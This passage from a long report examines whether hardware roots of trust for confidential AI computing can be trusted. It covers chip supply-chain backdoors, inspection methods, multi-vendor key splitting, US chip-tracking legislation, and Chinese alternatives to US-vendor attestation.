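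Even an honest manufacturer has to depart from the published RTL. OpenTitan's *Hardware Interfaces* tells the creator to replace certain random constants before manufacture, including keys that scramble stored data. The default values are public, so leaving them in would be unsafe. Anyone can check reproducible firmware by compiling the source and comparing hashes, but a reviewer checking a chip would need the maker's private version of the RTL to know which differences were legitimate.

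The closed random number generator may be the best place for a backdoor. It is part of a block of analog circuits that also contains the clocks and the sensors that detect physical attacks, and Nuvoton controls most of the settings for the block's countermeasures, according to OpenTitan's *Analog Sensor Top Technical Specification*. Someone could replace the source of physical noise with a formula whose output looks random to everybody else, as Dual EC's did. The chip would still pass ordinary statistical tests, but whoever planted the formula might be able to calculate the secrets the chip generated. There is no evidence that anyone has done this to OpenTitan.

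The design of OpenTitan's fuses is partly open. The published controller restricts which parts of the chip may read which secrets, but a proprietary component underneath stores the bits and has its own debugging access. A reviewer can check the controller's rules but not whether the proprietary component can be used to bypass them.

Fewer people control the earlier steps than the later ones, but a change to an earlier step reaches more chips. A corrupted design tool or gate library could affect every chip made with it. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) points out that an insider, or someone who intercepts the files, could also tamper with the masks. These changes can be hard to find after manufacture. At the packaging stage, an attacker could single out a few chips meant for one customer.

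One proposed defence, logic encryption, aims to stop the foundry from understanding or usefully altering the design. The designer adds extra gates that make the chip malfunction until it receives a secret key, and loads the key only after the foundry returns the chip. Bellemare notes that attackers can target the key as it travels from memory to those gates. The method is meant to protect the designer from the foundry, so it does not help a customer who distrusts the designer.

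### Secrets that the maker never sees

The most delicate step is giving the chip its identity. OpenTitan's *Device Provisioning* does not trust the foundry or the packaging company to keep secrets. On the factory floor, it trusts only the chip itself and a server with an attached hardware security module with them. It also assumes that the two companies do not collude to defeat the check that a chip is genuine.

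The creator can choose between two methods:

| | Injection | Self-generation |
|---|---|---|
| Who generates the secrets | The factory server | The chip |
| What crosses the connection | The secrets, encrypted for that chip | Only the public key, going out |
| What the server signs | The chip's certificate | The chip's certificate |
| Could the creator keep a copy? | Yes, if the server records it | Not unless the chip or its software is malicious |

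Self-generation is safer for customers, but injection appeals to manufacturers because factory equipment generates good random numbers much faster than the chip does, and production-line time costs money.

As with Caliptra, the fields specified for the certificate do not record which method the creator used, and Google does not mention the method in its announcements of the production chip. Even if the chip generates its own secrets, it runs provisioning software that the creator has signed, and a malicious version of that software could quietly send the secrets out along with the public key.

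Bellemare proposes going further with physically unclonable functions (PUFs). No two transistors are exactly alike, and a PUF turns the differences between them into a number unique to the chip. The chip recalculates this number each time it powers up, so the fuses hold no key that someone could read with a microscope. An honest manufacturer cannot choose the number or make a second chip that produces it.

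The measurements vary with temperature, voltage and age, but a signing key must be identical every time, so designers add error correction. This often needs some stored data and gives attackers another target. One type of PUF avoids the noise by applying a high voltage to pairs of transistors until one in each pair breaks down. But researchers used an electron microscope to see which had broken, and reconstructed the key with very high accuracy.

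A dishonest manufacturer is a harder problem than noise, because it could replace the PUF with a circuit that returns a number it already knows, and the chip would behave normally. Sanctum, an academic TEE that uses a PUF, avoids this problem by assuming that the manufacturer may try to read the key but will build the chip as designed. Bellemare doesn't accept that assumption, and concedes that a PUF protects a key without proving anything about the circuits around it. A PUF could reveal changes to those circuits only if the key depended on the whole chip, so that any alteration produced a different key, and for now users still need another way to check what the factory built.

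### Looking inside the silicon

The most thorough way to check a chip is to take it apart. An inspector polishes or etches away one layer at a time, photographs each with a scanning electron microscope, and compares the pictures with the intended layout or with a chip known to be good. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) explains that this is still not conclusive, because some malicious changes affect only the dopants, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, and not the wiring. A microscope can reveal these changes in theory, but finding them in a large modern chip is extremely difficult. The paper also cites an estimate that good images of the contact layer, just above the transistors, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

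This inspection destroys the chip, so a buyer can examine only a sample and has to hope that the rest are the same. If the buyer picks the sample at random after delivery, the maker cannot know which chips to keep clean. Assuming the inspection never misses a change, the chance of overlooking the tampering is roughly:

chance of missing it = (1 − share of chips altered)^(number inspected)

Suppose a cloud company buys 1,000 chips and destroys 50 to inspect them. If the maker altered 100 of the chips, the company has less than a 1 percent chance of finding none of them. If the maker altered only one, the company has a 95 percent chance of missing it. Sampling therefore defends well against a foundry that tampers with a whole production run, but poorly against an agency that targets one chip in one server.

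The inspector also needs the chip's layout to compare the pictures with. Outsiders do not have OpenTitan's final layout, which includes the foundry's proprietary memories and the maker's private constants. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* uses a public set of microscope images with matching layouts, but those chips were made with older processes, labelled 90 to 28 nanometres, and current AI processors have much finer features.

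Infrared inspection leaves the chip working. Silicon is transparent to some infrared light, so a slightly modified digital camera can photograph a chip's circuits through its back while it is still on the circuit board. Andrew Huang, a hardware engineer, developed the method, and *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023) describes it. The photographs show the size and position of the larger blocks but not individual transistors. The paper suggests combining the method with self-tests, so that an attacker would have to make a change that was too small to photograph and did not affect the tests. Infrared inspection suits a small security chip with an exposed back better than a server processor under a metal lid and a cooler.

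X-rays could in principle show all of a chip's wiring in three dimensions without damaging it. Bellemare quotes researchers who consider this more promising than taking chips apart but still at an early stage. The sharpest images require a particle accelerator. Electrical tests are cheaper and compare each chip's power use or timing with the rest of the batch. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) includes this approach among its four families of methods. Such tests can reveal a few odd chips, but if a factory altered every chip in the same way, the altered behaviour would look normal.

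Bellemare proposes publishing the results of such inspections. After a non-destructive check, the inspector would enter the chip's public key, derived from its PUF, in a public record. A relying party could then look up the key instead of following a chain of certificates back to the manufacturer. It would have to trust the inspector and believe that nobody had altered the chip since the inspection.

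A root of trust would be easier to open and check if it were made in an older factory. A few foundries, including SkyWater in the United States and the German institute IHP, let designers publish the files that describe the foundries' manufacturing processes, at sizes from 90 to 180 nanometres. A root of trust made there could have a fully public layout, with features large enough to inspect. It would be slower and bigger than a modern chip, which is probably acceptable for a small security chip, but an EPYC processor or an NVIDIA GPU could not be made that way.

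## Can several vendors or organisations share the trust?

Several vendors can share custody of a key so that no single vendor's failure reveals it, but running a large AI model this way takes far more computing resources. Many proposals for sharing trust only add another organisation's signature to the chipmaker's, so that the relying party knows who manages the server. The relying party still depends on the chipmaker for everything else.

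### Adding the owner's signature

An attestation report does not show who has the server. Someone who has extracted keys from their own machine with a physical attack such as TEE.fail can therefore pass it off as a server in a guarded data centre. *TEE Anchor* lets any organisation that guards its servers, such as a cloud provider or a bank, vouch for each one. The organisation does the following once per server:

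1. It checks the chipmaker's signatures and reads the chip's identifier from the attestation report or the chipmaker's certificate.
2. It writes the identifier and the type of TEE into a certificate of its own, and signs this with a key that leads back to its own root.
3. It publishes the certificate.

Each time the server attests, the verifier adds two steps:

1. It checks the report as usual, up to the chipmaker's root, then checks the organisation's certificate up to the organisation's root.
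2. It compares the chip identifiers from the two chains and rejects the server if they differ.

The extra work added about 5.2 milliseconds, or 36 percent, to the ordinary check of an Intel TDX report. For SGX it added about 5.5 milliseconds, which was only 4.5 percent because that test included a call to a remote Microsoft service. The tool also handles AMD and Arm reports.

Requiring an organisation to endorse each server's chip defeats an attacker who has extracted an attestation key from their own server. The attacker can forge reports, but the chipmaker's certificate ties the key to that server's chip, which the organisation never endorsed. The relying party no longer accepts every genuine processor of a given model, so a key from the weakest one on the market is much less useful. The organisation can also withdraw its endorsement of a compromised server without waiting for the chipmaker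 to revoke anything.

The scheme does not restrain the chipmaker, which writes the certificate containing the identifier. The chipmaker could generate a new key, certify it as belonging to an endorsed chip, and attach the organisation's published certificate, and the identifiers would match. The organisation's certificate also contains the chip's public attestation key, but TEE Anchor does not use this key in its decision, because attestation keys change with firmware updates. Comparing the keys as well could catch a thief who had only the chipmaker's signing key, but not someone who could calculate the real chip's key from a retained secret. Malicious firmware signed by the chipmaker would also pass, because it would run on the endorsed server and report the correct identifier.

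Intel has a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE). *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft by Intel employees for the internet standards body IETF, defines a signed statement that a particular server belongs to a named owner. The owner, a cloud provider or a fleet manager signs the statement, rather than Intel. The relying party must decide separately whether to trust the signer.

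POE provides no way to revoke a single endorsement, so it relies mainly on expiry dates, which Intel's software sets to five years by default. An owner that sells a server can reset the server's identity, which makes the old endorsement useless. POE works only with SGX and TDX. AMD's VLEK also ties a server to a cloud provider, but AMD issues it.

### Adding a second chip

A forger can copy an owner's certificate because it is a fixed document, but a TPM, the server's separate security chip, can sign something new at every check. *Proof of Cloud* uses a TPM in its scheme, Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA).

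When the server starts, its physical TPM records hashes of the firmware and hypervisor. A virtual TPM, software that does the same job for one virtual machine, has a signing key that works only if those hashes match an approved state. The confidential virtual machine includes a hash of that key in its attestation report. The verifier sends a random number, receives signed evidence from both sides, and checks that their measurements agree. The cloud provider certifies the physical TPM, which links the evidence to the provider's data centre.

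The exchange takes roughly 0.6 seconds, including the ordinary attestation. The developers built it for Intel TDX, because SEV-SNP does not record measurements after launch in the way the scheme needs. Of the five cloud companies they compared, only Google offered everything needed for the stronger version, in which the customer rents a whole physical server.

An organisation other than the cloud provider can certify the TPM. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, which hosts open-source software, has published a design in which a company's own certificate authority, or an industry-wide one, certifies it. The foundation says the design is in production on processors from Hygon, a Chinese chipmaker, and that developers are extending it to AMD and Intel processors.

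| Scheme | Who adds the signature | Processors | What someone able to forge the chipmaker's evidence would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages servers | Intel, AMD, Arm | A copy of a published certificate |
| POE | The owner or someone acting for it | Intel | A copy of the endorsement |
| DCEA | A TPM that the cloud provider certifies | Intel | A new signature from an approved server |
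| CNCF design | A TPM that a chosen authority certifies | Hygon so far | A new signature from a virtual TPM |

The last two schemes make forgery harder only if the relying party requires both the chipmaker's evidence and the TPM's. If it accepts either one alone, an attacker needs to forge only the easier one. A cloud provider working with the chipmaker could also supply the TPM's signature itself.

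The CNCF says its design shares the root of trust between the processor and the TPM. Both sign evidence, but only the processor isolates the memory. The TPM is virtual and runs inside the protected environment, so malicious processor firmware could read the TPM's key and produce both the processor's evidence and the TPM's.

### Splitting a secret between vendors

Secret sharing divides a secret into pieces, called shares, which reveal it only when enough of them come together. The most common method, devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. The owner of the secret picks a random number and calculates a share for each machine:

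share for machine x = secret + random number × x

If the secret is 7 and the random number is 5, machines 1, 2 and 3 receive 12, 17 and 22. Any two machines can draw the line through their points and follow it back to its height at zero, which is 7. A single machine learns nothing, because a line through its point could lead back to any number. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed prime. To require three shares instead of two, the owner uses a curve that takes three points to determine.

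The messaging service Signal uses secret sharing to back up users' keys. *Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang and colleagues, 2024) describes how Signal divides trust among Intel SGX on Microsoft's cloud, AMD SEV-SNP on Google's and Nitro on Amazon's, so that an attacker has to defeat all three. The servers cost $0.0025 per user per year, and recovering a key takes 365 milliseconds. When the paper appeared in July 2024, part of the system had reached millions of users and Signal was still deploying the rest.

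However, a user cannot recover a key unless all three services are working. Signal accepts this because phones keep their own copy of the secret and can back it up again elsewhere. Only people who lose their devices before making a new backup would lose their data.

Machines can also use a shared key without putting it together. In a threshold signature, each machine computes part of the signature from its own share, and anyone can combine the parts. Multi-party computation (MPC) extends this to other calculations. *CoVault* (2022) defines MPC as several parties jointly computing a function without revealing their inputs. The machines can add two shared numbers by each adding its own shares, but they must exchange messages to multiply them.

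*TeeDAO* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) combines these methods on Intel SGX, Intel TDX and Hygon's equivalent, CSV. It periodically updates every share without changing the secret, by adding a random curve whose height at zero is zero. An attacker therefore cannot combine a share stolen before an update with one stolen after it. The machines also vote to remove any member whose attestation shows a known flaw. With seven machines, such a change took about 5.5 seconds. All the machines were on a very fast network, so a group spread across separate companies would probably be slower.

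The system relies on vendors to announce flaws, and a vendor that had planted a backdoor would not announce it. The protection against a dishonest vendor is a limit on how many shares its chips hold.

### What splitting gains if failures are independent

Suppose, for illustration, that each vendor has a 5 percent chance of a failure that exposes whatever its machines hold, and that one vendor's failure does not make another's more likely. The last column also uses 5 percent as the chance that a vendor's service is down when someone needs the secret.

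| Arrangement | Chance that the secret is exposed | Chance that it is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| A full copy with each of two vendors | 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Two shares, both needed | 0.05² = 0.25% | 9.75% |
| Three shares, any two needed | 3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.73% | 0.73% |
| Three shares, all needed | 0.05³ ≈ 0.01% | 14.26% |

Using a second vendor for a full copy of the secret raises the risk of exposure from 5 percent to 9.75 percent. Splitting the secret between the two vendors lowers the risk to 0.25 percent. Requiring two of three shares is a reasonable compromise for a key that must be both secret and available.

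A server with an AMD processor and an NVIDIA GPU belongs in the first row. A failure at either company can expose the model, so on these assumptions the combination is riskier than depending on one company for both chips.

### What the vendors have in common

The benefit of splitting shrinks quickly if one event can affect every vendor. Suppose each vendor's total risk is still 5 percent, but there is a 1 percent chance of an event that hits all of them. The separate risk for each vendor is then about 4.04 percent:

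chance that both shares leak = 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0404² ≈ 1.16%

That is more than four times the 0.25 percent in the table. Requiring a third share lowers the risk only to about 1.01 percent, because adding shares cannot reduce it below the probability of the common event.

TEE.fail shows that several vendors' protections can realistically fail together. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* reports that it defeats the latest protections from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA. The main cause is that Intel and AMD both chose memory encryption that turns the same data at the same address into the same ciphertext, which lets an observer recognise repeated values. Intel maintains in its *TEE.fail* (2025) statement that such physical attacks are outside the scope of its products' protections.

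An attacker could exploit this with attestation keys extracted from their own machines, without breaking into three guarded data centres. They could pose as a share-holder for each vendor and wait for a customer to send the shares. An owner's endorsement would stop this, so adding signatures and splitting secrets work better together than alone.

Different types of machine may also come from the same company. Xu and colleagues tested a group of one SGX machine, one CSV machine and two TDX machines in which any two shares could reveal the secret, so a flaw in TDX alone would have been enough to expose it. Their group of seven had the same weakness, with three TDX machines and a threshold of three. These were speed tests, and the system can limit how many machines of each type take part. But it assumes that flaws in different TEEs are unrelated, which is doubtful for SGX and TDX because Intel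 makes both and TDX relies on SGX enclaves to sign its quotes.

Vendors are also linked in less obvious ways. The Taiwanese foundry TSMC makes both AMD's server processors and NVIDIA's GPUs, while Intel makes its own server processors. Chips that contain Caliptra share its flaws. Software can also be a common cause of failure, since Signal writes the code that runs in all three of its TEEs and the app that sends them the secrets.

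Intel, AMD and the three clouds that Signal uses are also all American. Splitting a key among them helps, because a government would have to compel several companies, and one might resist or reveal the order. But their failures would not be independent, since they all answer to the same government. A customer worried about state pressure could require shares from chips by chipmakers in two rival countries, such as Intel and Hygon. Neither government could obtain the secret from its own chipmaker alone, but either might be able to block access to it. Tests by Xu and colleagues suggest this combination is technically workable.

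### Keys are easier to split than models

An AI company could sensibly use threshold signatures for the key that approves its software releases. Machines from different vendors could each hold a share of the key and produce signatures together. This suits a release key because it is small, the company rarely uses it, and a delay of a second does not matter.

Splitting the key that decrypts a model's weights achieves less, because it protects the key in storage but the server that runs the model still needs the whole key. Suppose machines from Intel, AMD and Amazon each hold a share and release it only after checking the server's attestation. If the server has an AMD processor, someone with AMD's secrets can forge that attestation, and all three machines will accept the same forgery.

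Phala, a confidential computing project, proposes a network of this kind to manage the keys of many applications. If a hardware secret leaked, the network could reject the affected product line and let applications keep their keys and move to other chips. This would make recovery easier once somebody had discovered the leak, but until then each application would still depend on the chip it was running on.

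To remove that dependence, the machines would have to run the model on shares of its weights without ever combining them. Xu and colleagues found that adding TEEs to MPC slowed most tasks by less than 10 percent and the worst by up to 18 percent, compared with MPC alone. But MPC alone is already far slower than ordinary computing, and their tasks included encryption, regression and route-finding rather than large language models.

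A language model performs billions of multiplications for every token, the word or part of a word that it produces at each step. The 2023 paper on PUMA, an MPC system for three parties, reports that generating one token with LLaMA-7B, a small model by today's standards, took about five minutes. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take almost 42 hours, while a single ordinary GPU can generate dozens of tokens per second with such a model. The gap was a factor of thousands in 2023, though newer methods and hardware may have narrowed it considerably. PUMA also assumed that all three parties would follow the protocol, and protecting against a party that cheats takes more time.

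Even if MPC became fast enough, each party would want an accelerator to run its part. If all of them used NVIDIA GPUs, a failure at NVIDIA could expose every share. The parties would need accelerators from different companies, but few companies offer one with a TEE.

For now, a company running a large model can more easily rely on the existing division of trust between the chipmaker and the operator. *Confidential Federated Computations* (2024) uses the same division in a system that processes users' private data.

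## What do China's backdoor accusations and US chip-tracking bills change?

China has accused NVIDIA of putting backdoors in its chips but has not published evidence. The US Congress is close to passing a bill that would require companies to track the AI chips they export. One tracking method uses the same keys and firmware as attestation. The bill would mostly affect buyers outside China, who would have to decide whether they still believed NVIDIA's assurances.

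### The H20 affair

On 15 May 2025, eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House of Representatives. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) says they aimed to stop smugglers from taking export-controlled chips into China. The original text, Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), gave the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to require location verification in exported chips. In July, the White House's AI Action Plan also recommended exploring location verification.

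China's Ministry of State Security warned on 21 July that some foreign chips might contain backdoors added during design or manufacture. It suggested that people in sensitive posts could use Chinese chips instead. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned NVIDIA to explain "vulnerabilities and backdoors" in the H20, a GPU that the US government had recently allowed the company to sell in China again.

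Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) translates the regulator's statement, which gave three grounds:

- NVIDIA's chips had recently turned out to have serious security problems.
- US lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips.
- American AI experts had said that NVIDIA's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were mature.

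None of these identifies a backdoor in the H20. The first doesn't name a flaw, and the other two concern what Congress wanted and what NVIDIA might be able to build. The regulator ordered NVIDIA to submit supporting documents but offered no technical evidence, and apparently hasn't published any since. But outsiders can't rule out a backdoor, because the GPU's security firmware is closed.

NVIDIA replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a means of remote access or control. A few days later, NVIDIA's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argued that hackers would exploit a kill switch, a built-in way to disable a chip remotely. It cited the Clipper chip, an encryption chip that the NSA promoted in 1993. The US government was to have access to the chip's keys, and researchers soon found serious flaws in the design. NVIDIA distinguished such hardware from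 optional software that the user controls, like a phone's "find my phone" feature.

A summons can lead to a formal review, though it is not itself a penalty under Chinese law. After the American memory chipmaker Micron failed such a review in 2023, some Chinese operators of critical infrastructure had to stop buying from it. Chinese officials also blocked domestic technology companies from buying NVIDIA's hardware after security reviews, according to Parameter's *Can New Tracking Software End the $160 Million Smuggling Crisis*. In January 2026, China let three of its largest technology companies buy NVIDIA's more powerful H200, according to a Reuters report cited by the Washington Examiner.

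Given that approval, Beijing probably did not consider every NVIDIA chip too dangerous to use. It may have accepted a risk in commercial data centres that it would not accept in government ones, or it may have used the accusation partly to help Chinese chipmakers. NVIDIA has since stopped selling licensed H200s in China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips last quarter (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*).

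### Locating a chip by timing its reply

In ping-based location verification, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends a chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it, and the landmark measures how long this took. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives after 1 millisecond must have come from no more than 150 km away. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* gives the example of a chip that is supposed to be in Malaysia. Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,500 km from the Chinese mainland, so a landmark there could rule out mainland China if the reply took less than 10 milliseconds.

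A slow reply proves much less, because the chip might be far away or the network might be busy. Signals in optical fibre also travel at only about two-thirds of the speed of light, along cables that rarely run straight, so the calculated limit is usually much larger than the real distance. The Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit that supports the bill, puts the method's precision at about 50 miles. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate of about 20 miles at best. A signal travelling at the speed of light would cover 20 miles and return in about 0.2 milliseconds, so even a short delay inside the server would spoil such a precise measurement.

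The method doesn't need that precision to tell Malaysia from China. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper, calls it the most promising approach because it is harder to fake than GPS. GPS signals are also too weak to get through the walls of a data centre.

The timing of a reply is useful only if the reply comes from the right chip, so the chip signs it. Suppose a smuggler moves a GPU to China and leaves an ordinary computer in Malaysia to answer the pings. If the GPU's private key is still inside the GPU, the computer has to forward each random number to China and wait for the signature, and the added delay reveals the move. If the smuggler has extracted the key, the computer can sign the reply itself, and the GPU appears to still be in Malaysia.

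Location verification therefore depends on the same things as attestation: the chip's identity key, the firmware that protects it, and the certificates that lead back to NVIDIA. According to the Center for AI Safety, location verification could run over the secure channels NVIDIA already uses for remote attestation, so existing chips would need only a software update. Someone with NVIDIA's certification keys could fake a chip's location as well as its attestation.

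Physical attacks like those on AMD and Intel processors matter more here than in a guarded data centre, because a smuggler owns the chip and can take as long as necessary to extract its key.

### Reporting a location and disabling a chip

A chip that reports its location can keep working wherever it is. Disabling it remotely requires a mechanism in the chip that responds to a shutdown command or prevents it from running without a valid licence. Anyone who controlled or stole the signing key for those commands or licences could then shut down other people's computers. A shutdown wouldn't by itself reveal a model's weights, but the AI company would lose the use of the server.

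The Chinese regulator mentioned tracking and remote shutdown together, and some American proposals have also combined them. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who used to design chips, told Reuters in May 2025 that he wanted rules to track chips and to stop unlicensed ones from starting (*US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*). Foster cosponsored the Chip Security Act, which concerns tracking. He now plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

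The Center for AI Safety quotes a clause in the Chip Security Act that bars interpreting the bill as requiring a kill switch or geofencing (limits on where a chip works). The clause would reassure buyers only if it remained in the final law, and even then a later Congress could require either one.

NVIDIA could in principle also disable a particular chip without a special circuit, by signing firmware that won't run on it. The owner would have to install that firmware, so this is much weaker than a hard-wired switch. NVIDIA would have this power even if, as it says, its chips contain no kill switches.

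### What the House committee passed

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved an amended Chip Security Act on 26 March 2026. The vote was 42 to 0, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*, a copy of the bill's record. The chairman said in the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026) that the United States needed confidence that exported chips would not end up with the Chinese military.

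The committee's version requires a "chip security mechanism" that can, as far as practicable, reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip. The Commerce Department could choose a mechanism that isn't a feature of the chip, such as on-site audits. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, also listed certifications by American companies that keep control of the chips, ping-based verification, and other methods that the department might approve.

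Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a supporter of stronger controls, compares the committee's text with the original:

| | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| First mechanisms required | Within 180 days of the act becoming law | Within one year |
| Rule on reporting possible diversion and tampering | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | Within one year | Within two years |
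| After the assessment | The department must require the mechanisms it considers appropriate | The department may require them, within two years |

Rehman complains that stronger mechanisms might not arrive until about four years after the act passes. She also objects that the act allows "periodic" audits rather than requiring surprise ones, since a smuggler with enough warning could hide the evidence.

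The reporting rule could cause trouble for honest operators. If a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip had not gone to a forbidden destination, the company would have a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism before having to inform the Commerce Department. If the mechanism relied on pings, a slow network could start that process. The bill would also allow, but not require, the department to keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip.

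By July 2026 senators planned to attach the act to the annual defence bill, along with two other bills on chip exports, according to Sen. Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). One of these, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of NVIDIA's Blackwell-class chips to China for 18 months. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, endorsed the measures on 3 December. Faisal writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. As of 4 December, Congress had not released or passed the final defence bill.

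If both acts pass, NVIDIA won't be able to sell its best chips to China, and most of the chips companies have to track will be in other countries.

### Whether tracking would work

The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes NVIDIA, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told MIT Technology Review in November that NVIDIA representatives had said in technical discussions that they could of course do the tracking. They put nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's questions.

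Foster wants the bill to pass, so his recollection of a private conversation is not strong evidence by itself. But one of NVIDIA's own products supports his account. In December 2025 the company announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their GPUs and can indicate where they are. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software estimates location from data about the servers and from communication delays, and that it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. This makes the association's doubts about feasibility less convincing for NVIDIA's chips, though not necessarily for those of its other members. It also doesn't show that the software can catch a determined smuggler.

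*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, is the most careful public assessment. Its researchers compared methods by how verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable they were. They favoured pings, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. They concluded that such a system would be affordable but not cheap, and that it would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive. They also warned that its significant shortcomings had received too little attention.

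CSET recommends letting companies try different methods before the government settles on one. It also wants an independent organisation, certified by the Commerce Department, to run the landmark servers, because a chipmaker would have a conflict of interest in checking its own customers. This would divide the work of tracking, but NVIDIA would still certify the keys that sign the replies.

### Would an open mechanism reassure buyers?

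Supporters of tracking argue that a public, limited function is nothing like a backdoor, which gives somebody hidden access. The Center for AI Safety says the ping software would be transparent and the chip's owner would control it. Buyers could examine the software, watch what it sent and check its behaviour against the law. They cannot inspect secret help that an agency obtains under surveillance law. Some buyers might find the function useful, since an AI company may want evidence that the GPU holding its model is in the agreed country.

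Opponents of chip tracking worry about security and reputation. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that location features could expose the systems that depend on the chips. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, asks whether such controls would preserve global trust in American technology. In *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer would rather have the government vet customers and supervise resellers more closely.

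The security objection depends on where the tracking code runs. If open software outside the confidential virtual machine requests a signature that the GPU can already produce, it doesn't need to read the model or the customer's data. Software inside the virtual machine would become part of the trusted computing base, and customers would have to check it as carefully as everything else there. The stronger mechanisms that the bill allows for later might need changes to closed firmware or circuits, which outsiders could not properly examine. The bill's supporters have a sound argument for simple pings, but it doesn't extend to whatever the Commerce Department might require several years from now.

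A chip-tracking law would damage NVIDIA's credibility whatever the technical details. If American law requires the company to include a function for the government, a foreign buyer has to trust that there isn't also a hidden one, and publishing the required function can't prove that. The requirement would also give the government and NVIDIA a routine reason to discuss how the chips identify themselves, and a buyer would struggle to tell those discussions from a secret request.

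NVIDIA has already weakened its own distinction between hardware controls and optional software. On 30 November 2026 it announced that it would require neoclouds (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to run Fleet Intelligence. The software still isn't a kill switch, and Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that it is available as an open-source project. But NVIDIA is making it mandatory for these customers before Congress has passed the bill, and has not said when the requirement will start.

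China's government is the only foreign one whose reaction is well documented. In July 2026 its embassy in Washington rejected the plan to put the three bills into the defence bill, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). In the quoted statement, the embassy complained about damage to supply chains but did not repeat the accusation about backdoors.

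Elsewhere the reactions come mainly from businesses. New US rules require licences to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at an American server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that these rules risked "vilifying an entire region". He said his company would still adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get approval for GPUs. Buyers who need the chips may install the software whether or not they believe NVIDIA's assurances.

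## What has China built in place of US-vendor attestation?

Chinese companies have built confidential computing for server processors that doesn't need Intel's or AMD's keys, and two of them, Hygon and Huawei, have extended it to their own AI accelerators. Each uses its own root key instead of an American company's. HyperEnclave, from the payments company Ant Group, is designed to work without any processor maker's key.

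| Technology | What isolates the workload | Whose key vouches for it | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hygon CSV | Security coprocessor and encrypted memory | Hygon's | In production |
| Huawei Kunpeng, with virtCCA | Arm's TrustZone and Huawei's firmware | A certificate authority's, apparently Huawei's | Available |
| Huawei Ascend | Isolation inside the accelerator | Apparently Huawei's | In Huawei's own AI assistant |
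| Phytium | TrustZone and Phytium's security extensions | Not established | Little public detail |
| HyperEnclave | A small hypervisor | The TPM maker's | In use at Ant Group |
| Penglai | A small monitor on a RISC-V processor | Whoever builds the chip | Research |

### AMD's design with Hygon's keys

In 2016 AMD licensed its first Zen processor design to joint ventures with a Chinese partner, in a deal worth about $293 million. Hygon sells the resulting server processors. In June 2019 the US Commerce Department put Hygon on its Entity List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies, and AMD said it would not license later designs.

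Hygon's confidential virtual machines use a technology called CSV. A white paper by OpenAnolis, an open-source operating system community that Alibaba Cloud helped found, describes CSV as Hygon's own development and lists three generations. CSV1 encrypts a virtual machine's memory, CSV2 also encrypts its processor state, and CSV3 adds memory isolation. AMD's SEV went through the same three stages, but CSV3 is probably Hygon's own work because AMD introduced the third stage in 2021, after Hygon had lost access to AMD's designs.

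The older parts are plainly AMD's. Hygon's *csv-rs 0.1.0*, a programming library for requesting and checking attestation reports, still calls the security coprocessor the "PSP", AMD's former name for it. Hygon also kept the key types of the original SEV, down to the numbers that identify them in certificates:

| | AMD's original SEV | Hygon's CSV |
|---|---|---|
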